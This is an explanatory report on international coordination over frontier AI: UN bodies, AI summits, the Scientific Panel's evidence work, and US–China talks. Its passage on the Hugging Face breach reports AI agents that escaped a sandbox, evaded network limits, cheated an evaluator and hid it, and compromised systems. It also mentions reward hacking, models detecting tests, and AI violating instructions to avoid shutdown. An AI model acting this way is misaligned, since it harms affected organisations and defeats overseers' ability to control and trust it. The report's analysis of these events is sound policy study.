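# International Coordination and Benefit Sharing for Frontier AI in the United Nations and the AI Summits

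## What states are negotiating, and where

Since 2023, governments have been negotiating how to find out what the most capable artificial intelligence systems can do, what their makers should promise, whether any of those promises should become law, and how countries that build no such systems might share in the gains. The negotiations take place in the United Nations, where all 193 member states have a seat; at a series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023; and in smaller groups that choose their own members, such as the G7, made up of rich democracies. No single body is in charge. Most of the texts so far are not legally binding, and much of the argument is about whether they should be.

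### Frontier AI and who can build it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A general-purpose system can do, or adapt to, a wide variety of tasks, unlike one built for a single job such as reading retinal scans. A model that counted as frontier AI when ministers met at Bletchley no longer does, because newer systems are more capable. The products change every few months, but the small group of companies that makes them changes slowly.

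The usual way to show how few countries lead in AI is to count compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a UN body of 40 experts who assess evidence but do not make policy, gave figures in its first report for the 500 largest known AI supercomputers in 2025. The United States had 75% of their computing power, China had 15%, and the other 190 or so countries had 10%. The cost of such machines explains much of this gap. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which also puts the American share at about 75%, reports that the leading machine of March 2025, xAI's Colossus, contained 200,000 AI chips, cost $7 billion in hardware and needed as much power as 250,000 households.

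The percentages are uncertain. Epoch AI, a research group that kept a database of over 500 such machines, estimated that its list covered only 10–20% of the world's capacity as of March 2025. It thought the overall distribution was broadly representative, but companies and countries report unevenly, and anyone with a reason to hide a machine would be undercounted. The ranking of the countries is probably reliable, but the 75% figure is not precise enough to base a formula for contributions or votes on.

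Notable AI models are somewhat less concentrated than compute. Institutions in the United States produced 59 in 2025, those in China 35 and those everywhere else 13, so China had about a third of the models with far less than a third of the compute. Private firms made 91% of the models. As the Scientific Panel points out, this leaves many decisions about safeguards, access and release to companies, which is why governments seek promises from companies as well as from each other. Some countries outside the United States and China also have bargaining power. The Panel lists steps in the supply chain where a single provider has 80% or more of the world market. These providers include ASML in Europe, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in East Asia, which makes the chips.

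### What coordination is supposed to fix

Some harms from AI cross borders. On 23 September 2026, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an AI agent (a system that plans and acts towards a goal with little supervision) built by the American company OpenAI had accessed a government health statistics database (NYU Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). Australian law covers the database but is hard to apply to a laboratory in another country where engineers trained and tested the agent.

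Competition also discourages caution. Suppose two governments are each considering a rule that developers must test every new model for three months before release. If both adopt it, neither falls behind the other. If only one does, its companies reach the market three months late, so each government has a reason to drop the rule even though both would prefer that everyone test. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), warned of such a "race to the bottom" on safety and rights. This reasoning holds only if delay is expensive and part of the damage from a careless release falls on someone else, and people dispute both conditions in particular cases.

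Some of AI's gains also bypass poor countries. In India, AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness, and the Scientific Panel credits the programme with saving thousands of patients' sight. The programme worked alongside an existing care network that got those patients into treatment. In a district without an eye clinic, the same software would diagnose patients but do little to get them treated. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, said in a United Nations statement, "The benefits land where institutions, skills and data already exist." Benefit sharing means deliberately trying to change that by giving people and states that do not develop frontier AI a part of its gains, whether as access, compute, money, skills or influence.

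Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first in the more than 1,500 written submissions that organisers collected before the UN's first meeting on AI governance in July 2026. Capacity-building means developing the skills, data, infrastructure and institutions a country needs to use and govern AI. Most other groups put safety first, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Governments write the UN's texts, which probably explains why so much of those texts is about development.

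### Four kinds of text

A General Assembly resolution is a decision of the UN's full membership. It does not generally create legal duties for states in their own affairs, but it can direct how the UN itself operates, and its verbs show how strong each provision is. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), better known as resolution 79/325, "establishes" the Scientific Panel, "requests" the Secretary-General to recommend its members, and only "encourages" states and companies to help pay for the work. The Assembly adopted it without a vote, which means that no state insisted on a ballot, though some may have had reservations about parts of the text.

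A declaration is a text that governments endorse politically. The AI summits have mostly produced declarations, and a government that ignores one risks only embarrassment. A company commitment is a public promise by a firm, such as those that AI developers made at the Seoul summit in 2024. No court or treaty body can enforce it, but the firm that makes it also decides whether to test a model or hold it back.

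A treaty is a written agreement that legally binds the states that consent to it. Its name doesn't determine its legal status. Treaties can be called "conventions", "agreements" or "protocols", while the Global Digital Compact is not a treaty, although "compact" suggests a contract. Consent usually takes two steps. A state first signs the treaty, which shows that it intends to join and gives it a limited duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. It then agrees to be bound by ratifying the treaty, normally after its parliament or another domestic body has approved. The treaty sets the number of ratifications needed for it to enter into force, and it binds no state until then.

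The number of states that sign a treaty can be much larger than the number bound by it. If 29 states sign a treaty that requires ten ratifications, none of them has to carry out its terms before ten have ratified. The treaty then enters into force for those ten, often after a fixed delay. The other 19 are not bound until they ratify too, which some may never do.

### From Bletchley to December 2026

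On 26 October 2023, a few days before the Bletchley summit, the UN Secretary-General convened the High-level Advisory Body on AI, with 39 members from 33 countries, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. The Body's final report, in September 2024, centered on how unevenly countries were represented in AI governance. The Body looked at seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including the principles of the OECD (whose members are mostly rich economies) and the Bletchley Declaration. It found that 118 countries had joined none of them: 48 of the 54 in the African group, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and one in the two groups that cover Europe and its close partners.

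The seven members of the G7 had joined all seven initiatives. No other country could have done so, because one of the initiatives was a G7 statement open only to members. The finding that 118 countries had joined none is harder to dismiss, although the count excludes the UN's own resolutions and participation through the European Union or the African Union.

The Advisory Body made seven recommendations:

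- an international scientific panel on AI
- a policy dialogue on AI governance, twice a year
- an exchange for AI standards, to keep a register of definitions and ways of measuring AI systems
- a network of capacity-building centres offering expertise, compute and training data
- a global fund for AI
- a global framework for AI training data
- an AI office in the UN Secretariat

The Body kept the fund deliberately modest, aiming to "put a floor under the AI divide". It noted that none of the world's top 100 high-performance computing clusters capable of training large models was in a developing country, evidently not counting China as one. It thought it unrealistic to promise poor countries compute that even the richest struggle to get. The Body also recommended no agency for monitoring, verification and enforcement, which it called "harder functions" that might become necessary if the risks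 grew more acute.

Three days after the report came out, the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact as an annex to a larger text, the Pact for the Future. Adoption was in doubt until the meeting itself. More than ten states had broken the "silence procedure", under which a draft counts as agreed unless someone objects by a deadline, and Russia submitted an amendment to the Pact as the meeting opened, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States*. The amendment failed. The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* has five objectives: closing digital divides, widening the benefits of the digital economy, making digital space safe, open and respectful of human rights, governing data fairly, and improving international governance of AI. Under the fifth, states committed to creating the panel and the dialogue. On the fund, they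 only asked the Secretary-General for "innovative voluntary financing options" (United Nations, *Objective 5.9*). He has since proposed a $3 billion Global Fund for AI.

Resolution 79/325 then established the promised Panel and Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and limited both to non-military AI. The Advisory Body had wanted the Dialogue to meet twice a year and let states share news of serious AI incidents. The General Assembly instead chose one meeting a year, of up to two days, and left incidents off the list of topics. The first Dialogue, held in Geneva in July 2026, drew delegations from 163 countries, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

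The table sets these steps beside the summits and the smaller groups.

| Date | Event | Kind of text |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | First AI summit, Bletchley Park | Declaration |
| 21 March 2024 | General Assembly on safe and trustworthy AI (78/265) | Resolution |
| 21–22 May 2024 | Second AI summit, Seoul | Declarations, company commitments |
| 1 July 2024 | General Assembly on AI capacity-building (78/311), led by China | Resolution |
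| 5 September 2024 | Council of Europe opens its AI convention for signature | Treaty |
| 19 September 2024 | Advisory Body's final report | Expert report |
| 22 September 2024 | Global Digital Compact | Annex to a resolution |
| 10–11 February 2025 | Third AI summit, Paris | Declaration |
| 26 August 2025 | General Assembly creates the Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue (79/325) | Resolution |
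| December 2025 | United States launches Pax Silica, a group on AI supply chains | Declaration |
| 16–20 February 2026 | Fourth AI summit, New Delhi | Declaration |
| 15–17 June 2026 | G7 summit in Évian, with AI executives at a working lunch | Declarations |
| 1 July 2026 | Scientific Panel's first report | Expert report |
| 6–7 July 2026 | First Global Dialogue, Geneva | Co-chairs' summary |
| July 2026 | 29 states sign the agreement creating the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), Shanghai | Treaty |
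| 23 September 2026 | UN Security Council's first meeting on the safety risks of frontier AI | Briefing |
| September 2026 | United States and China agree on handling AI incidents | Narrow bilateral deal |

Only two of these entries are treaties, and neither came out of the UN or the AI summits. States first held the Global Dialogue 22 months after promising it in September 2024. By comparison, the Scientific Panel records that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be hard for general-purpose models, rose from 8% to 45% in the 16 months up to the spring of 2026. Interest has grown, with AI coming up in 128 of the 194 statements at the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022, according to a count cited by the NYU Center on International Cooperation.

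### The calendar for 2027

A new Secretary-General takes office on 1 January 2027. The second Global Dialogue follows in New York on 3–4 May, co-chaired by the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. Unlike their predecessors, they are required by resolution 79/325 to hold consultations among governments and "agree on common understandings" about priorities for governing AI.

Switzerland will host the next AI summit in Geneva on 21–22 June 2027, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a notice from BAKOM, the Swiss federal communications office. Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The summit is separate from the UN's Global Dialogue, which met at the same exhibition centre in July 2026. Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* reports that the United Arab Emirates is due to host the following summit in 2028.

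The high-level meeting to review the Global Digital Compact should fall in the last four months of 2027, though published dates conflict. Tanner and colleagues have it coincide with the New York Dialogue in May 2027, while the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) gives September 2027. The Compact, as quoted in the United Nations' *Follow-up and review action 13*, places the meeting "during the eighty-second session of the General Assembly". That session should open on 7 September 2027, according to IISD's *82nd session of the UN General Assembly (UNGA 82)*, so May is too early. The meeting should also take place before the end of the year, because the Assembly referred in December 2025 to "the 2027 high-level meeting", according to IISD's *UNGA Adopts Outcome of High-level Meeting on WSIS+20*. September fits, but the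 UN page gives no day and allows until September 2027 for consultations on the meeting's format.

Resolution 79/325 also lets the Assembly use this meeting to decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue on their present terms. The resolution describes the Dialogue as annual but names venues only for 2026 and 2027, and participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues took this to mean that it has a mandate for only one more session. The scope of the review is also undecided. Schoemaker (2026), in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, argues that a narrow review would only check progress on the Compact's own paragraphs, while a wide one could assess WAICO, Pax Silica, the G7's code and the other initiatives against a single set of expectations, with every affected country present. He works for the UN's university and so has an interest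 in a large role for the UN. Still, several of those groups choose their own members, and countries outside them have few other places to object.

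## Agreeing on the evidence

Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable AI models, and government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share, according to the Scientific Panel. When a company calls its model safe and a campaigner calls it dangerous, a diplomat often has no independent way to judge who is right. Governments have turned for help to the Scientific Panel itself and to the International AI Safety Report, which began at the Bletchley summit. Both summarise existing research, and neither involves testing models.

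### How the Scientific Panel works

An open call for the Panel's 40 seats ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Secretary-General then recommended 40 people. He had to choose them for their expertise and balance disciplines, regions and sexes, with no more than two members of any nationality. The 19 women and 21 men come from 37 countries, and only the United States, China and Germany have two members each.

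The General Assembly appointed the Panel's members in February 2026, after the United States asked for a recorded vote. The United States and Paraguay voted against, 117 states voted in favour, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The other 72 member states did not vote. The American delegate called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". US allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, the Inquirer reported. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to its Russian member, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a large state-owned bank.

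Members serve for three years, until 11 February 2029. They serve in a personal capacity, which allows two Americans to sit on the body even though their government voted against it. Resolution 79/325 requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. In March 2026 the members elected as co-chairs Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

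The Panel must write a yearly report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI and present it to the Global Dialogue. It can also publish thematic briefs when it thinks them necessary, and update the General Assembly up to twice a year. Its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". For example, the Panel may report that a safeguard fails in tests, but not tell governments to ban models that rely on it. UN staff support the Panel, but the UN does not review or approve its findings.

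### The first report and the evidence dilemma

The Panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before the first Global Dialogue. Ressa said at the launch that the members had written it in about a month and a half, using figures that ran through May, according to a United Nations transcript. It covers seven domains:

- AI science and where it is heading
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
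- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

The Scientific Panel reported large benefits from AI, such as AlphaFold's predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, which over 3 million researchers now use. It also reported current harms, including the spread of AI-generated child sexual abuse material and deaths linked to chatbots that reinforced their users' beliefs. It warned above all that AI's capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to measure or control them.

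Evidence about AI is hard to agree on partly because tests of AI models are becoming less reliable. A model may have seen the answers during training, so a high score can reflect memory more than skill. On many tests the best models now score close to 100%, so the results can't show which of them is more capable. Some models can also detect when they are being tested. If such a model refuses every dangerous request in a test, that is weak evidence of how it will respond to real users. In laboratory settings, AI systems have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and the Panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions.

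The Panel calls the resulting problem for governments an "evidence dilemma" because they need evidence to make good decisions, but clear evidence may arrive only after the chance to act has passed. The Panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. Bengio said at the launch that a study of AI's effect on jobs takes one to two years. If the trend holds, systems at the slower rate will handle tasks about 3.3 times as long by the end of a one-year study (2 to the power 12/7). At the faster rate, they will handle tasks 64 times as long by the end of a two-year study (2 to the power 24/4). Employers adopt new systems much more slowly than this, so the effects on jobs should also change more slowly. Still, by the time a labour minister receives a careful study, the systems it covers will no longer be in use.

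Acting early also carries risks. The Panel reports a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among American workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. A government that legislated on the American figure alone might be addressing a problem that its own country doesn't have. Bengio suggested that governments look for decisions that would remain sound in several possible futures, including one in which progress soon stalls.

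### Why the Panel makes no recommendations

Journalists at the launch repeatedly asked the co-chairs what governments should do, and the co-chairs declined to answer. One asked why the Panel had not proposed an international body to examine models before release. Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the Panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence. He argued that mixing questions of truth with questions of preference distorts the truth. Ressa gave a more practical reason, which was that Washington, Beijing and Manila can all use a report without prescriptions. Mila, the research institute that Bengio founded, reports that the co-chairs described the report as a common baseline for all governments.

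A reporter from the news agency AFP objected that 30 years ago climate scientists had also mostly stuck to describing the problem, that this hadn't worked, and that many of them had since begun telling governments what to do. Bengio answered that the Global Dialogue exists to handle policy and that scientists can campaign in their own names, as he and Ressa both do. UN officials can also press for action. In the report's press release, Secretary-General António Guterres urged leaders to act "together, and without delay", Xinhua reported.

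In practice the Panel has not kept facts and preferences entirely apart. It wrote in its preliminary report that shared financing, including the fund the Secretary-General has proposed, "may help" countries to develop AI. Ressa said the report's section on democracy firmly favours regulating the systems that spread persuasive content over policing individual posts. Both positions come close to advice, but the rule has probably kept the Panel from endorsing any particular treaty or agency, which is where governments disagree most.

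### The breach of Hugging Face

The Panel's first thematic brief shows how the Panel handles a recent incident whose meaning is disputed. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one, had hacked into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts a large open collection of AI models and datasets (Sherman, 2026, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*). OpenAI had been testing the models in a "sandbox", a computing environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The models got out and used a previously unknown software flaw to break in, and OpenAI's staff didn't know for several days (Perrigo, 2026, *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*).

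*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, gives a longer account, drawing on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face and an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator. Between May and July, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests bypassed network restrictions and communicated across runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems, and no human directed the individual steps.

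In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio said researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if three conditions held at once. The system would need a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what its developers intended), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that let it do so. The Panel found that all three were present in this incident, which occurred outside the laboratory.

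Ordinary training can produce a misaligned goal. Developers reward an agent for high scores, and if cheating produces high scores, the training reinforces cheating. Researchers call this reward hacking. For instance, an agent that earns points for solving security exercises may learn to look for the answer key. The new exploit is evidence of the second condition, capability, and the leaky sandbox and slow detection are evidence of the third.

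The Panel defines loss of control over an autonomous system as a situation in which people cannot count on being able to steer, restrict or stop it. OpenAI failed to constrain its agents, but people eventually stopped the activity. The Panel doesn't predict a severe loss of control or estimate its probability or timing. It doesn't treat that uncertainty as reassuring either, because stopping these agents doesn't show that people could stop more capable ones that are better at hiding what they do.

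This is a careful position, but the press release doesn't always keep to it. It says the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity was neglected, then adds that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". An incident in which a company neglected basic precautions cannot show that those precautions no longer work.

Some critics think the Panel misread the case. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the agents did what OpenAI had set them up to do. In their view, the company gave the agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and left the rules weak, so harmful shortcuts were the logical route. They object to the brief's language about agents "willingly" making a "sacrifice", which they think attributes motives to software, and they would put legal liability ahead of technical fixes.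 In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) add that investigators who talk of rogue agents could end up making the company's defence for it. A US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have opened inquiries.

In a partial reply, the Panel's brief states that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, and that this behaviour follows from "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". The brief also discusses liability, but notes that courts would struggle with causation, what counts as reasonable care, and losses too large for one firm to pay.

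Both readings can be true, since a company can be negligent in containing agents that its own training made prone to cheat, but they imply different ways to prevent a repeat. If poor containment was the whole problem, stronger sandboxes and the threat of lawsuits should be enough. If training regularly produces agents that look for ways around their restrictions, containment will have to improve every time the agents do. Bengio argues for the second view on the grounds that other researchers have also observed misaligned goals, so the case doesn't rest on OpenAI's mistakes alone. How often such behaviour recurs in well-secured systems matters much more to this question than whether an agent has anything like a motive.

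The case also shows why no country can rely on its own evidence alone. The developer and the victim were both American, but Sherman notes that a Chinese open-source model helped with the defence. The Panel concluded that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern. It presented as options the methods that aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity use to handle similar problems, including incident reporting and independent scrutiny.

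### Three ways to organise the science

The International AI Safety Report is older than the Panel and narrower in scope, covering only the capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI. The governments at Bletchley commissioned the series. For *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a representative to an advisory panel, and over 100 experts contributed. Bengio chaired this report too, and he and the other experts had full discretion over its content.

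The report came out in February 2026. At the New Delhi summit that month, Bengio named autonomous agents as a key emerging risk, according to Digital Watch. These agents can run for long periods, use passwords and the internet, and interact with each other, all of which reduces human oversight. OpenAI's agents began doing much the same three months later, but no government or company had any duty to act on Bengio's warning.

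The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that has assessed climate research since 1988, gives governments far more control. They help decide what its reports cover, review the drafts, and approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line, while scientists remain responsible for assessing the evidence. If the Scientific Panel had followed this procedure, delegates would have had to approve its sentence saying there is no guarantee that agents follow instructions, and a government with a large AI industry could have held out for softer wording.

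| | Scientific Panel | International AI Safety Report | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked for it | UN General Assembly | Governments at the Bletchley summit | Two UN agencies |
| Who controls the text | 40 members | Chair and expert writers | Scientists, with governments approving the summary |
| Pace | Yearly, plus briefs | Yearly | Six to seven years per cycle |

Line-by-line approval is slow and invites political fights, but a government that has approved a sentence can't easily disown it later. A seven-year cycle would be useless for frontier AI. The International AI Safety Report is quick and free of government editing, but 164 UN members nominated no one to its advisory panel. Some of them were represented through the European Union or the UN. The Scientific Panel is also quick and free of government editing, and it has a much broader political base because the whole General Assembly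 could vote on its members. Its Hugging Face brief appeared two months after OpenAI's announcement, though as an "advance unedited version". Governments have accepted the Panel's membership, but they have not agreed to anything it has written.

Bengio's leading role in both AI reports helps keep them consistent. It also means a negotiator shouldn't count agreement between them as independent confirmation.

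The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* offered a compromise in which an advisory council could add dissenting footnotes, change a report's wording by a two-thirds vote on each amendment, and approve the final text. On a council of 30, 20 members could have rewritten a finding, but no single government could have blocked one. The General Assembly did not give governments this role.

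### Is the Panel independent?

A week after the preliminary report appeared, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the Panel had not established its independence from industry or states. The Panel's report names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund financed by technology wealth) but omits how much each gave and on what conditions. It also contains no declarations of members' interests. Tucker and colleagues noted that the Panel criticises developers for testing their own models while relying heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them, including the estimate of how fast the length of tasks AI can complete is doubling. They said none of this was evidence of capture. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel.

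The UN's published answers address part of this criticism. Members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict, and neither the UN nor its staff can alter the findings. But readers can't check these disclosures unless they are published. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps them confidential and has a committee review them. Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to follow the Agency's more open model and to set up a conflict-of-interest committee that can exclude members from particular topics. The issue already matters because four of the 40 members hold their main jobs at large American technology companies, according to Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations, June 2026).

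Tucker and colleagues also accuse the Panel of smoothing over disagreement, which seems partly right. The Panel does set conflicting studies side by side, as with the American and Danish figures on jobs, but it never shows where its own members differ. Ressa called the report the minimum that all 40 members agree on, but according to its disclaimer, it reflects only a "broad consensus" and no member is expected to endorse every point. Readers therefore can't tell which findings were unanimous. In February, diplomats and experts at a meeting summarised in the United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026) had recommended making disagreements explicit and explaining the assumptions behind them.

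Oweke worries more about the balance between independence and political support than about too little independence. The science loses credibility if governments interfere too much, but governments ignore scientists who work in isolation. He represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, and reports that they wanted governments to have some link to the Panel and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. The two sides settled on a vague resolution that left the Panel to write its own rules of procedure, whereas governments write the IPCC's.

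Bengio replies to calls for more government involvement that people who had watched the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries advised the Panel to keep science and policy apart. The American vote gives him some support, because the United States objected to the UN dealing with AI at all, and a chance to edit the Panel's reports would probably not have won it over. Developing countries, however, asked for a role and didn't get one.

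Oweke and his fellow critics want the Panel to be open about how it reaches its conclusions, as does at least one government that voted for the Panel. On the day of the appointments, Britain's delegate urged the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish what they agreed. The Panel can do this without new money or another resolution, and its next annual report is due in time for the Global Dialogue in May 2027.

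## Choosing a forum

The Scientific Panel presents its evidence to the Global Dialogue, but governments that want to act on it have at least five other places to negotiate. Their choice of forum largely determines who can object, whether companies take part and what kind of text results. It also determines whether the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, both take part.

| Forum | Who belongs | Are both AI powers there? | What companies may do | What it can decide | Next meeting |
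|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Dialogue | All 193 UN members | Both are members; the US sent working-level officials in 2026 | Speak and make written submissions | Nothing binding; "common understandings" in 2027 | New York, 3–4 May 2027 |
| AI summits | Governments the host invites | Both have attended | Attend and make their own commitments | Declarations | Geneva, 21–22 June 2027 |
| G7, with its Hiroshima Process | Seven rich democracies; the EU also takes part | US only | Meet leaders by invitation; report on their own safety practices | Declarations and a voluntary code | 2027 |
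| Pax Silica | The US and 23 other signatories | US only | Join supply-chain projects | Non-binding statements; projects with US funding | Not announced |
| WAICO | States that join its treaty (29 signed in July 2026) | China only | Take part in the linked Shanghai conference | Cooperation among its members | Not announced |
| US–China talks | Two governments | Yes | Come as a leader's guests | Deals between the two governments | Miami, mid-December 2026 |

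The G20 group of large economies is another possible forum, since the United States and China both belong to it. Both countries signed the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies at its 2026 innovation meeting in Chapel Hill, according to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety*.

### What the Geneva Dialogue produced

The first Global Dialogue brought together more than 3,000 people, including over 60 ministers and representatives of more than 1,000 organisations outside government, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Delegations came from 163 countries, and only 30 UN members were missing. The agenda had four themes: AI's opportunities, the divide between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and oversight.

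Organisers had spent six months consulting beforehand. In their written submissions, governments put capacity-building first and most other groups put safety first, but the gap may be smaller than it sounds. The reply by the OECD (2026) suggests that respondents could choose up to four priorities from a list of seven, so a ministry could choose both capacity-building and safety. If the rankings come from that question, they show how often each group chose a theme, and a low rank for safety doesn't mean that governments opposed it.

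The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published their summary in September. They saw four areas of "emerging convergence", which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so investment and cooperation are essential.
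- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN's universal membership makes it a distinctive place to work on this together.

Few governments would dispute any of these items, none of which includes a test for models, a threshold for action or a sum of money. Safety had its own plenary session in Geneva but is not a separate item on this list, where risk appears mainly as something to weigh against opportunity.

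According to the NYU Center on International Cooperation, the co-chairs also admitted that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised disagreed about how much Geneva had achieved. Several saw it as the first real opportunity for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance, while others found the discussion there abstract.

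### The harder task for New York

The Dialogue in Geneva could end with a summary because the co-chairs wrote it themselves and no government had to accept its wording. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* describes the Dialogue as a discussion forum without binding outputs. That will still be true in New York, but the new co-chairs must get governments to agree on the "common understandings" that resolution 79/325 calls for. The result will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact later in 2027.

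Governments read a sentence much more carefully when they have to agree on it than when somebody else has signed it. "Capacity-building is a priority" would pass easily, but "Developers should submit frontier models for government approval before release" would almost certainly fail, because the United States has ruled out such a system at home. Its executive order of June 2026 asks developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access before release, and disclaims any mandatory licensing or clearance. A sentence between these two might ask each government to name an office that receives reports of serious AI incidents, which would be useful without committing anyone to a particular kind of regulation.

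The President of the General Assembly appointed the two co-chairs on 16 October 2026, about six and a half months before the meeting. They would probably do better to seek agreement on two or three useful sentences than on a long list of themes.

### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI on 14 May 2024. The talks produced no major agreement, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. More than two years then passed without another round (Xiao, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to restart the dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

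In September, Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to hold a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

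The U.S. and Chinese governments use different names for the subject of their talks. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to use that term. The Chinese text calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI, but researchers normally use it for systems far more capable than people. A rule about "SI incidents" could therefore cover almost all AI incidents or almost none, depending on which meaning the reader applies.

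The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed to involve humans in "any military decisions". He also described the agreement more narrowly, saying that no "major military operation" would start without a human. An automated defence system that picks its own targets would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. The Chinese readout in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reports that Xi urged that AI always remain under human control, but doesn't mention a military agreement. Even so, direct talks have the advantage that they can cover military AI, whereas the Global Dialogue may deal only with non-military AI.

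Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). As of 17 November, there was no public statement on who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

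### Where governments want to negotiate

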